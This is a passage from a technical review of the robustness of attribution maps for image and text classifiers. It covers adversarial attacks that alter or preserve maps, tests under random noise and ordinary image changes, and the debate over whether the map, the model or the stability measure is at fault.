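To find out how far the maps of trained networks can change, researchers have searched for the small perturbations that change them most. Ghorbani and colleagues carried out the first such search in 2017 and published it in 2019. They state the task as an optimization problem:

$$\max_\delta\; D\big(\phi(x), \phi(x + \delta)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\text{ and the same predicted label.}$$

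Here $D$ measures how different the two maps are, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any pixel value. Ghorbani and colleagues first divide each map by the sum of its scores, so a perturbation can't succeed just by making every score larger.

There are too many perturbations to try them all, so the search starts from the original image and repeatedly changes it a little in the direction that increases $D$. In a ReLU network there is usually no such direction. In the earlier example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1.00, 0.99)$, the gradient map is $(1, 0)$. Changing either feature by 0.001 leaves the map the same, so the slope of $D$ is zero, even though a slightly larger change would flip the map. With a softplus of $\beta = 100$ in place of the ReLU, the score of $x_1$ is 0.73 and falls steeply as the gap between the features closes, so the slope of $D$ now points towards the corner.

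Ghorbani et al. and Dombrowski et al. use softplus only while searching for a perturbation. They then test the perturbed image on the original ReLU network, so the smoothing does not cause the changes they report.

### The first demonstration

Ghorbani and colleagues tried three versions of $D$. The top-k attack lowers the total score of the $k$ pixels that originally ranked highest. The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and the targeted attack raises the total score inside a region the attacker chooses.

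They ran the first two on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image network, classified correctly. The maps came from the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation that divides up the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for a reference input. The label stayed the same in every case and the network's confidence hardly changed.

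For comparison, every pixel value was also moved up or down at random by 8 of the 255 brightness levels. This reduced the top-1,000 overlap to less than 30% for all three methods. The random change replaced most of the top pixels but did not scramble the maps completely, since unrelated maps would overlap by about 2%. A low overlap after an attack is therefore weak evidence that the search achieved much. However, the searched perturbations reduced both overlap and rank correlation much further than the random ones.

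The difference is clearer in the pictures, where random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and affected only small patches, while the mass-centre attack moved the bright area to another part of the photograph. The top-k attack was about as effective as the mass-centre attack by overlap and rank correlation, but it changed the maps' appearance less. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the distance the centre of mass moved matched the visible change best. This fits the four-pixel example, in which a map shifted by one pixel scored as unrelated to the original on the ranking measures.

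Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack by all three measures, on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, probably because a perturbation has to change the gradients at many points between the baseline and the image, not just at the image itself. But the attacks still changed its maps substantially.

There are no average results for the targeted attack, because someone has to choose a sensible region for each photograph. In one example, SqueezeNet correctly recognized a trailer truck before and after the attack, but afterward the maps from all three methods highlighted a cloud above the truck.

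### Imposing a chosen map

Dombrowski and colleagues went further and tried to reproduce an entire map of their choice. Given a target map $h^t$, they look for an image $x'$ that minimizes

$$\|\phi(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x') - f(x)\|^2.$$

The first term is small when the new map resembles the target. The second is small when the network's outputs for all classes, not only the winning one, stay close to their original values. The number $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two. The formula has no term for the size of the perturbation, so they compared the two images afterwards to check that the change was hardly visible.

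They tested six methods on the network VGG-16: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and pattern attribution (a variant of the backward pass that uses learned patterns). For each method, they drew 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and tried to alter one photograph so that its map matched the other's. For example, they gave a picture of a dog the map of a cat. The new maps closely resembled their targets for all six methods. The predicted labels all stayed the same, and the network's outputs typically changed by only about 0.001. Another target was an image of the words "this explanation was manipulated". Three other networks and CIFAR-10 gave comparable results.

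The change in the maps was therefore not caused by the network becoming less sure of its answer. The result also shows that average sensitivity is a poor guide to the worst case. Guided Backpropagation had a lower average sensitivity than the gradient map in the measurements of Decker and colleagues, but an attacker could still replace its maps.

Dombrowski and colleagues found that an attacker can choose the map almost freely. Sarpong and Commey overstate the evidence when they say the two studies show that the change in the map can be made arbitrarily large for standard gradient-based methods, including Grad-CAM. Neither study attacked Grad-CAM, and when each map's scores are positive and add up to 1, two maps can differ by at most 2 in total.

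They picked the photographs at random, so the result holds for typical photographs and not just a few unusual ones. The perturbations, however, are extremely untypical. In the one-unit model from the previous section, with equal weights and a 224 by 224 colour image, suppose each pixel value moves up or down at random by the same amount. The chance of reaching even 5% of the worst possible effect is less than one in $10^{80}$. So it may be that almost every image has a nearly identical neighbour with a very different map, but ordinary noise almost never produces that neighbour.

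### Changing the prediction and keeping the map

Adversarial perturbations are better known for changing a network's label. Attribution maps looked like a possible defence, because an image altered to cause a wrong label often has an odd map that a human reviewer could notice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, tested this defence by attacking the label and the map together. Their attack minimizes

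$$\ell_{\text{prd}}\big(f(x'), c_t\big) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{int}}\big(\phi(x'), m_t\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The first term is small when the network confidently predicts the wrong class $c_t$, and the second is small when the map resembles $m_t$, which is usually the map of the unaltered image. This is almost the reverse of the earlier experiments, which kept the label and changed the map.

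The study covered 1,000 ImageNet photographs, two networks (ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169) and four ways of making maps. Besides the gradient map, these were:

- CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM;
- Mask, which searches for a small area whose replacement by noise lowers the class score;
- RTS, a second network trained to produce maps directly.

The attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96% to 100% of the photographs, about as often as an attack on the label alone. To compare two maps, Zhang and colleagues divided the area that both highlighted by the area that either highlighted. This ratio averaged above 0.5 for every method and above 0.9 for RTS. For two areas of equal size, a ratio of 0.5 means that each shares two thirds of its pixels with the other. Some of the maps had therefore changed noticeably, but they still looked plausible. The attack also worked on a competition-winning classifier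 of skin lesions.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the target map with a randomly placed patch. The attack still produced the wrong label at least 99% of the time, and the maps resembled the patch. An attacker can thus choose the label and the map almost independently, so a normal-looking map is poor evidence that nobody has tampered with an image.

The gradient map was the hardest to keep in place. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a short argument about integrated gradients. If the unaltered image $x$ serves as the baseline for the altered image $x'$, completeness means that the scores add up to $f_c(x') - f_c(x)$. Their absolute values must then add up to at least that much:

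$$\sum_i |\phi_i| \;\ge\; f_c(x') - f_c(x).$$

A large change in the prediction therefore requires large scores. Zhang and colleagues use the left-hand side as a stand-in for the difference between the two ordinary maps, so their argument makes a conflict plausible but doesn't prove a limit on the attack. They also note that the limit may be too loose to stop an attacker.

They next checked whether an image designed to fool one method also fools the others. The table gives the average distance between the maps of the original and the altered image on ResNet-50, where a small number means that the altered image's map looks normal:

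| Map compared | Attack on gradient map | Attack on CAM | Attack on Mask | Attack on RTS | Attack on label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Mask | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RTS | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

For instance, an image designed for the gradient map has a CAM map about as unusual as one from an attack that targets only the label. Zhang and colleagues conclude that transfer between methods is low. Some does occur, though. Every attack made the Mask map look more normal than the label-only attack did, and images designed for CAM partly fooled RTS.

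These results suggested showing reviewers the maps of several methods at once, but Zhang and colleagues see two problems with this. Different methods give different maps even for unaltered images, so a discrepancy doesn't prove an attack. And an attacker who knows which methods are in use can add a term for each one to the formula. The table also concerns attacks that keep a map looking normal. Whether a perturbation designed to change one method's map also changes the others is a separate question, and it matters more for the stability of a combined map.

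### What the attacker has to know

All three studies calculate gradients through both the network and the attribution method, so the attacker needs the network's weights and must know how the map is made. Zhang and colleagues call this assumption realistic because someone who can only send inputs to a model could train an imitation of it and attack the imitation, but they didn't test this. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2023) pursues the same two aims without access to the model's internals. It reports that the attack changed the label at a consistently high rate while keeping the CAM maps similar to the originals.

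Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *eXIAA*, return to attacks that leave the predicted label unchanged. They argue that earlier attacks on maps received little attention because their requirements were impractical. Their attacker sees only the model's predictions and maps, and makes a single change instead of running a search. The attacker takes an image from the class that the network ranked second and mixes faint traces of it into the photograph.

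The maps changed much more than under random noise at the same nominal strength, but the mixed images also differed slightly more from the originals than the noisy ones did, which may partly explain the gap. Pesce and colleagues tried strengths ranging from unnoticeable to quite visible. Their main measure, the summed difference between the maps as a percentage of the original scores, also rises if all the scores merely get larger. The study is good evidence that an attacker without the weights can disturb a map, but weaker evidence that such an attacker can control what the map shows.

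### Vision transformers and vision-language models

The early attack experiments used convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition before transformers. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) still described attribution methods as highly non-robust, and they included a transformer among their five test networks. But the attacks they cite as evidence of non-robustness are from 2020 or earlier.

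Pesce and colleagues found their attack more effective on the transformer ViT-B/16 than on the convolutional network ResNet-18. This held for gradient maps, integrated gradients and a SHAP variant. However, they compared only one pair of networks, which differ in size as well as design.

In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked three transformer versions of CLIP, a vision-language model that converts images and texts into lists of numbers and matches those that are similar. Its maps show how closely each patch of an image matches a text such as "bench". The label comes from a separate summary of the whole image, so the maps don't show how much each patch contributed to the label and are not attributions in the strict sense.

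The attack tries to make the map match another text, such as "ground", while the label stays the same. No probability changed by more than 0.004 on average. Babadi and Karimipour report the patches shared by the two top-k sets as a fraction of all the patches in either set. Converted to top-k overlap, the results are roughly as follows:

| Dataset | Top patches that stayed in place |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62% to 71% |
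| MS-COCO | 71% to 76% |
| Flickr30k | 84% to 93% |

These changes are moderate and do not support Babadi and Karimipour's claim that explanations can be manipulated arbitrarily. Babadi and Karimipour also do not compare the attack with random noise. When they removed the term that is supposed to move the map, the attack left about 84% of the top patches in place, compared with 88% for the full attack. By this measure, the term did not help, although they describe the result as confirming that it was necessary.

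When they tried images designed for one version of CLIP on another, 74% to 92% of the top patches stayed in place, so the effect carried over only weakly in most cases. They call the attack grey-box, meaning the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, but it uses gradients, so in practice the attacker needs the weights. This is a minor obstacle for CLIP, whose weights anyone can download.

Another experiment on transformers found fairly small effects. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, attacked the labels of ImageNet photographs and checked how well the maps still matched the outlines of the objects. With a method that combines gradients and relevance scores, 73% of pixels were right under attack, compared with 80% in an earlier study without an attack. Grad-CAM showed no sign of damage, with 67% under attack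 and 64% in the earlier study. But the attack was not aimed at the maps, so the experiment probably underestimates what a dedicated attacker could do.

Attacks can clearly change transformers' maps too. It is still unclear whether these maps are easier or harder to manipulate than those of older networks, because the studies, apart from the comparison by Pesce and colleagues, use different attacks, kinds of map and measures.

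### Attacks on text

Attacks on text replace, misspell or delete words, because a word can't change by a small amount the way a pixel can. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (2022) introduces an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms and needs no access to the model's internals. On five datasets, the attack changed the words' attribution scores more than random substitutions did, while the predicted class stayed the same. Some substitution rules even worked without querying the model under attack.

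The effect of an attack depends heavily on the type of change. In *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (2022), misspellings that preserved the label substantially changed the word scores in about 88% of 872 sentences. Deleting a single word did so in only 7%, and searching for the most effective deletions raised this to 32%. Integrated gradients changed little under the deletions. Misspellings may have a larger effect because the model can split a misspelled word into quite different pieces, even when the misspelling looks minor to a person.

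A word substitution that looks harmless can still change what a sentence means. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) examined four word-substitution attacks designed to change the labels that the language model BERT assigns, partly by asking people to judge the substitutions. They concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve the meaning. If substitutions designed to change explanations have the same problem, many of the changes in word scores are reasonable responses to a different sentence.

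These studies concern classifiers. There appears to be no comparable attack from 2025 or 2026 on word or token scores in language models that generate text. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) reports the nearest result, for a different kind of explanation that describes a model's internal state as a list of concepts. It found that changing one token could alter these lists considerably in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, although the internal state barely changed.

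### Attacks outside research

The attackers in these experiments were researchers, and the harms they describe are hypothetical. Babadi and Karimipour imagine a radiologist who doubts a correct diagnosis of pneumonia because the map highlights an irrelevant part of the X-ray. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) warns of a threat to systems that help judges make bail decisions.

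Someone who can alter an image before it reaches a model would often gain more by changing the predicted label than by changing the map. Changing only the map is worthwhile if a person acts on it, for example by choosing where to take a biopsy. The organization that runs a model may have a stronger motive, such as hiding that the model's decisions depend on race, but it can alter the model instead of perturbing inputs. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment in which a model discriminated on real data while its LIME and SHAP explanations showed no sign of this.

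## Measurements under random noise and ordinary image changes

Images vary in everyday use because cameras add noise, software compresses files and patients move during scans. To measure the effect on attribution maps, researchers add random noise or make an ordinary edit to an image, then compare the maps before and after. The results are more relevant to everyday use than those from attacks, because ordinary noise almost never produces the perturbations that an attacker searches for.

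### An early comparison of seven methods

The 2018 study by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola falls between an attack and a noise test. To compute the local Lipschitz estimate described in the first section, they searched for the worst case near each input, as an attack would, but the search was short and could change each feature by at most 0.1.

They began with tabular data, where each input is a row of numbers. They used LIME and SHAP to explain random forests, which combine many decision trees, and found that almost identical rows had considerably different explanations. The differences may be partly due to the models, because a random forest's output jumps whenever a feature crosses one of its thresholds.

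Next they compared seven methods on 100 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset: LIME, SHAP, the gradient map, gradient times input, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records the change in the score. The search found significant changes for all seven, most notably for LIME. Adding plain Gaussian noise to one digit barely changed the class probability but greatly changed the LIME and occlusion maps.

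The search was too slow to run on more than a few ImageNet photographs. One was the bull mastiff from the first section, whose map changed markedly while its probability stayed almost the same. This was the worst case the search found for that photograph, so we can't infer from it how often such changes occur.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that methods that perturb the input, such as LIME, are less stable than gradient-based ones. LIME and SHAP estimate their scores from random samples, so two runs on the same input can differ. The Lipschitz estimate magnifies this difference when it divides by a tiny change in the input. It also depends on the scale of the scores, which varies between methods. In the example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$, Shapley values barely moved while the gradient flipped, but those were exact values, which have no sampling noise.

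Later evidence on this ranking is mixed. The review *Recent Advances in Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Magnetic Resonance Imaging* reports that Douglas and Farahani added slight noise to brain scans and found layer-wise relevance propagation more stable than LIME. But another review, *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, reports that layer-wise relevance propagation and Guided Backpropagation were the methods most vulnerable to noise, and that their maps changed by more than 40% under minor perturbations. This result also conflicts with the low sensitivity that Decker and colleagues measured for Guided Backpropagation. The evidence that LIME is unstable is stronger than the evidence for the general ranking of the two families.

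### A shift that the network cancels

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested the maps with a change that has no effect on the model's output at all. They added the same constant $m$ to every image and adjusted the constant (bias) terms in the network's first layer to compensate. A first-layer unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$ gets the new bias $b - w^\top m$, so its value stays the same:

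$$w^\top(x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b.$$

Everything after the first layer and the gradient are therefore also the same. Only the numbers that encode the image have changed, just as the same temperature has different values in kelvin and Celsius.

In their main experiment, a small network classified MNIST digits, which are white (1) on black (0). A shift of $-1$ changed white to 0 and black to $-1$. Gradient times input assigns zero attribution to any pixel with the value 0, so black pixels received none before the shift and white pixels received none after it. The map changed although the network's output for each image stayed the same.

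Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero failed for a similar reason. Zero represented an all-black image before the shift and an all-white one after it. When the baseline was the darkest value in the data, it shifted along with the images and the maps stayed the same. Layer-wise relevance propagation also failed. The gradient map and Guided Backpropagation passed, as did PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which use patterns learned from the data. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method whose maps it averaged.

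The black baseline works only if the shift is the same for every pixel. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern to every image, the pattern showed up in the integrated gradients maps with either baseline. PatternAttribution still passed because its reference point depends on how the data vary, which adding a constant doesn't change.

For gradient times input, the shift can be chosen to produce a particular map. If $x$ is the input, $g$ is the gradient and $m$ is the shift, the new map is $g_i(x_i + m_i)$, so $m_i = s_i/g_i - x_i$ gives any desired score $s_i$ wherever the gradient isn't zero. Kindermans and colleagues used a drawing of a cat to construct such a shift.

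This test shows that two developers with equivalent models can get different maps just because they encode black differently. They can avoid this by normalizing their images the same way, although Kindermans and colleagues note that normalization doesn't guarantee reliable maps under other transformations. The test doesn't measure robustness to noise, because the shifts it uses are not small.

### Rotation, brightness, compression and noise

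Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, tested a wider range of ordinary changes on about 70,000 images. The changes were a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel sideways shift, a 50% increase in brightness, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 (on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1) and strong JPEG compression. They compared maps only when the label stayed the same.

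One of their measures is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps in small windows:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu\mu' + a}{\mu^2 + \mu'^2 + a}\cdot\frac{2q + b}{v + v' + b}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the two maps' average scores in the window, $v$ and $v'$ are the variances of the scores, and $q$ is their covariance. The small constants $a$ and $b$ prevent division by zero. Identical maps have an SSIM of 1.

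The table gives the ImageNet results, averaged over four networks and all five changes. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rescale rank correlation so that 0.5 means no correlation, and they measure overlap as the number of shared top features divided by the number that appear in at least one top set. The table shows both converted to the usual measures, but the overlap values are approximate. GradientSHAP estimates Shapley values from gradients.

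| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation | Top-100 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 48% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.21 | 11% |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | 7% |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 13% |

Grad-CAM was clearly the most stable. LIME had the lowest combined score, as the 2018 study would suggest, but only because its SSIM was low. Its rank correlation was about the same as GradientSHAP's. The methods ranked in the same order by combined score on CIFAR-10 and MS-COCO, but the networks were not trained further on those datasets, so the ImageNet results are more informative.

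Grad-CAM's advantage comes at least partly from its coarseness. For a convolutional network, its map is a 7 by 7 grid enlarged to the size of the photograph, so each cell is 32 pixels wide and small local changes largely average out. The top 100 is a much stricter test because the highest 100 of a map's about 150,000 scores cover only a tiny spot around the peak. Even a slight movement of the peak can replace most of them.

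Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar also report that geometric changes disturb the maps more than changes in brightness or noise do. The combined score is 0.50 for geometric changes and 0.56 for the others. They conclude that testing only with noise overestimates robustness. But they compare the maps position by position without rotating them back. When an image is rotated by 15 degrees, a pixel that is 100 pixels from the centre moves about 26 pixels, so a map that followed the object perfectly would count as unstable. The gap is therefore weak evidence that explanations are less robust to rotation.

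It is also unclear how many images support each result. The paper reports that, on average, 63% of ImageNet images kept their label after the five changes, but even the highest rates it lists for each change average only 41%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

### Variants of Grad-CAM under noise

*Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps* (Sarkar, Bora and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods from the Grad-CAM family on four networks and 1,000 images from each of five datasets. The study applied several kinds of noise and blur, JPEG compression and adversarial perturbations.

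They divided each photograph into segments and ranked these by their average score. To compare two rankings, they averaged the top-$d$ overlap over all depths $d$:

$$\text{RBO} = (1 - p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|T_d(x) \cap T_d(x + \delta)|}{d}, \qquad p = 0.9.$$

The highest-ranked segments count most, with about 65% of the weight on the first ten depths. A method's consistency is the median overlap over images whose label stayed the same. Its responsiveness measures how well a low overlap indicates that the label has changed, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The final score is consistency times responsiveness, so a method can't get a high score by returning the same map for every image.

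With ResNet-50 and Gaussian noise added to ImageNet images, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.419, Grad-CAM 0.374 and EigenCAM 0.215. Grad-CAM++ weights the gradients differently at each position, while EigenCAM ignores the predicted class and shows the main pattern in the network's last layer. Grad-CAM++ also scored highest in the main comparisons for every network and dataset. But at the lowest noise level, EigenCAM scored highest, at 0.650. Sarkar and colleagues explain that slight noise rarely changes the label, so consistency matters more, but that EigenCAM falls behind once labels start to change.

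Several of the numbers don't fit this explanation. A map that never changed would have a consistency of 1 and a responsiveness of 0.5, so it would score 0.5, not 0.215. The scores for medium and high noise are identical for every method. The weakest motion blur is one pixel wide, which leaves a photograph unchanged, but the six methods' scores for it range from 0.23 to 0.64. The study is at best weak evidence that Grad-CAM++ is more robust than Grad-CAM, and we can't use its figures to determine how stability depends on the noise level.

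### Medical images

In medicine, scanners, lighting, patient movement and file compression alter images. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) adds tissue staining to the list. It advises checking that maps stay consistent across hospitals, because fine detail in a map can reflect a particular scanner or stain instead of the tissue.

Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, compared ten attribution methods on eight networks. They reduced the contrast of images of skin lesions, compressed them or added speckle noise. Compression and speckle noise lowered the networks' accuracy from at least 0.91 to between 0.72 and 0.83. The comparison includes images whose label changed, so some of the maps changed for good reason. The contrast results are easier to interpret, because accuracy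 stayed between 0.90 and 0.93. For the convolutional networks, the average SSIM under reduced contrast was:

| Network | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| VGG16 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

Grad-CAM++ was the most stable of the three methods on three of the networks, but the least stable on ConvNeXt, a newer design. The ranking also depends on the measure. By Euclidean distance, SmoothGrad was more stable than Grad-CAM++ on every network except ResNet-50.

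These results make it hard to call any network's explanations stable in general. ConvNeXt had the least stable Grad-CAM maps here, but Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar report that a smaller version of it had the most stable ones on ImageNet. Their figures for individual networks are doubtful, though, because the lowest Grad-CAM score among them, 0.79, is higher than their reported average of 0.72. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) compared maps from different stages of training and found that InceptionV3 looked more stable than DenseNet201 with one variant of Grad-CAM but less stable with another.

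It is even harder to say how transformers compare with other networks. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar found integrated gradients most stable on the transformer ViT-B/16. Repetto and colleagues used different attribution methods for transformers than for convolutional networks, so they can't separate the effect of the network from that of the method.

A stable map also doesn't show that the model works well on new images. Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage*, moved a classifier from specialist skin images to smartphone photographs. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 74% to 55%. The rank correlation between its maps before and after mild changes, such as blur and lower resolution, was about 0.5 for both kinds of image, although they tested only 16 of each.

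### Random seeds and settings

A map can also change when the image stays the same. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) used 1,735 ImageNet photographs, keeping the image and the network fixed and varying only the random seed or the settings of the attribution method. LIME's maps changed with the seed, because the seed determines what parts of the photograph LIME hides. SmoothGrad's maps changed with the number of noisy copies, although they often looked much the same.

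Occlusion results depend on the size of the patch used to cover part of the image. In a test with a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, patches up to 29 pixels wide produced a blank map, because covering so little of the ball hardly changed the score. For a ball 19 pixels wide, larger patches made the highlighted area much bigger than the ball. Nobody knows the size of the relevant object in advance, so no patch size is right for every photograph.

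When Bansal and colleagues changed the width of a 53-pixel patch by one pixel, the error in locating the main object varied by about 10% of its average, even though the maps were nearly identical by SSIM. For LIME, changing the number of segments caused about 130 times as much variation in one measure of faithfulness as changing the random seed, averaged over the dataset.

Randomness in the method can be mistaken for sensitivity to the image. On ResNet-50, Repetto and colleagues measured an SSIM of 0.61 or 0.62 between SmoothGrad maps made before and after reduced contrast, compression, speckle noise and an adversarial attack. Such different changes are unlikely to affect the maps equally. SmoothGrad probably drew new random noise for each map, so two runs on an unchanged image would have differed by nearly as much. Running each method twice on the same image would settle this.

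### How the results depend on the noise level

A method's apparent stability depends heavily on how much noise researchers add. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, random changes of 0.01 per feature flipped the gradient map for about 1% of inputs, and changes of 0.1 flipped it for 9%. Bansal and colleagues compared gradient maps of real photographs before and after adding a lot of noise. The average rank correlation was about 36 times higher for networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations than for ordinary ones. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the average for ordinary networks was below 0.03, so their maps before and after the noise were practically unrelated.

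*Beyond Accuracy* (Kanamugire and Djoumessi, 2026) tested six noise levels on networks that detect malaria parasites in images of blood cells. The rank correlation between Grad-CAM maps stayed above 0.9 under mild noise and fell as the noise increased. Blur changed the maps less, probably because it leaves the rough shape of the parasite intact.

The noise also worsened the networks' predictions. At the highest level of Gaussian noise, one network's accuracy approached 50%, which is chance for two classes, so changed maps are expected there. Moderate noise is more worrying for a doctor, because the labels often stayed correct while the maps had already begun to change. Even then, the model's response to the image may have changed somewhat. With up to 5% of pixels turned black or white, ResNet-18 still got every label right, but its confidence fell to about 94%.

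SSIM scores from different studies are hard to compare. *CAMEO* (2026) added Gaussian noise too slight to see (standard deviation 0.01) to 3,000 skin images. The average SSIM between Grad-CAM maps was 0.76, and for a quarter of the images it was below 0.7. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar found a higher average for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, 0.89, despite much larger changes to the images. The two studies used different networks and images and calculated SSIM differently, so a score of 0.76 is hard to interpret without a comparison under the same conditions.

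Noise tests are most useful for comparing methods on one network, with the same images, noise and measure. They can estimate how much a map typically changes under those conditions but can't rule out a large change from a rarer perturbation. In tests by Repetto and colleagues, Grad-CAM++ on ResNet-50 had an SSIM of 0.95 under reduced contrast but only 0.53 under an attack that changed each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels.

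## Is the map, the model or the measure at fault?

When two nearly identical images get the same label but different maps, researchers disagree about what is at fault. Some blame the map, because an explanation that stops applying after an invisible change is of little use. Others blame the model and think the changed map describes it correctly. A third group blames the measure, because they doubt that the map has changed in any way that matters.

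### The explanation or the model

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give two arguments for why similar inputs should get similar explanations. First, an explanation should be valid around an input and not only at that point, so it has to stay roughly constant nearby. Second, people may want to use it to predict what the model would do with a slightly different input, which works only if the explanation approximates the model for all nearby inputs.

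Ghorbani and colleagues add that users draw wider conclusions from a map. A doctor who sees that one area of a tissue sample led to a diagnosis may look for similar features in other patients, and many users think a map shows causes. If the map highlights a different area in an image that looks the same, neither conclusion is safe, even if both maps are mathematically correct.

But Ghorbani and colleagues also defend the methods they attacked. The gradient correctly measures the network's local sensitivity both before and after the perturbation, so they conclude that the maps differ because the network itself is fragile. They therefore suggest changing the network, for example with training that limits its non-linearity.

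This defence is strongest for the gradient. It doesn't work for LIME, whose maps can change with the random seed even when the image and network stay the same. It also assumes the user wants to know the effect of tiny changes. A doctor usually wants to know why the model called a scan malignant, not what would happen if one pixel became slightly brighter.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that how stable a map should be depends on its purpose. The same unstable map can therefore be useful to someone debugging the model and misleading to a doctor. This resolves much of the disagreement, but we still need good measurements to tell how much of a given change in a map comes from the model.

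### Small shifts and overlap scores

*Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) argues that much of the apparent fragility comes from measures such as top-k overlap, which count a one-pixel shift as a complete miss. It reports that, by these measures, random noise can look as damaging as a designed attack. In the ImageNet tests by Ghorbani and colleagues, however, designed attacks reduced the overlap much more than noise did.

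Kamath and colleagues propose measures that tolerate small shifts. Let $S$ and $T$ be the sets of top $k$ pixels before and after the perturbation, and let $N_w(S)$ contain every pixel within $w$ rows and $w$ columns of a pixel in $S$. The new scores are

$$\frac{|S \cap N_w(T)|}{k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{|N_w(S) \cap T|}{k}.$$

With $w = 0$, both are the ordinary overlap. For rank correlation, they first replace each pixel's score with the average over its window.

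The new scores are often much higher. On the MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing, only about 40% of the top integrated gradients pixels stayed the same after a top-k attack. But more than 90% of the original top pixels were within one pixel of a new one, so the attack had mostly moved attribution between neighbouring pixels. For one photograph of a flower, the overlap was 14% by the ordinary measure and 40% with $w = 2$. It reached 95% when Kamath and colleagues also chose the top pixels so that no two were close together, which spreads them over more of the object.

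These increases are partly automatic, because wider windows also raise the score of unrelated maps. If 1,000 pixels are scattered at random over a 224 by 224 image, the windows around them with $w = 3$ cover about 62% of it, so two such maps would score about 62%. With this window size, Kamath and colleagues report scores of 71% to 79% for an ordinary ResNet-50 under random noise, compared with 26% to 38% for ordinary overlap. The top pixels of real maps cluster together, so the chance level is probably below 62%, but it is far above the 2% expected by chance for ordinary overlap. In the first section's row of four pixels, setting $w = 1$ raises the score from 50% to 100%, but the windows around the new top pixels cover the whole row, so any original map would score 100%.

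It is also unclear how low a determined attacker could push the new scores. When Kamath and colleagues redesigned the attack to target one of these scores, it did less damage than the original attack, even by that score. The high scores may therefore partly reflect a poor search for damaging input changes.

In a test of the new measure against human judgement, participants saw an image of a flower with its maps from before and after a perturbation, in random order. About 70% of the responses were counted as agreeing with the new measure and 30% with ordinary overlap. But a response counted for the new measure if the participant saw no difference between the maps, found them different but both relevant to the image, or preferred the perturbed map. Only a preference for the original map counted for ordinary overlap. The response of someone who noticed a large change could therefore count as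 evidence that the change was unimportant.

The criticism of overlap scores is convincing for noise tests and for attacks that only lower the overlap, but it doesn't account for the most striking attacks. When the highlighted area moves from a truck to a cloud, or a picture of a dog gets the map of a cat, the overlap score would be low even if it tolerated a shift of three pixels.

### Inputs that the model scores alike

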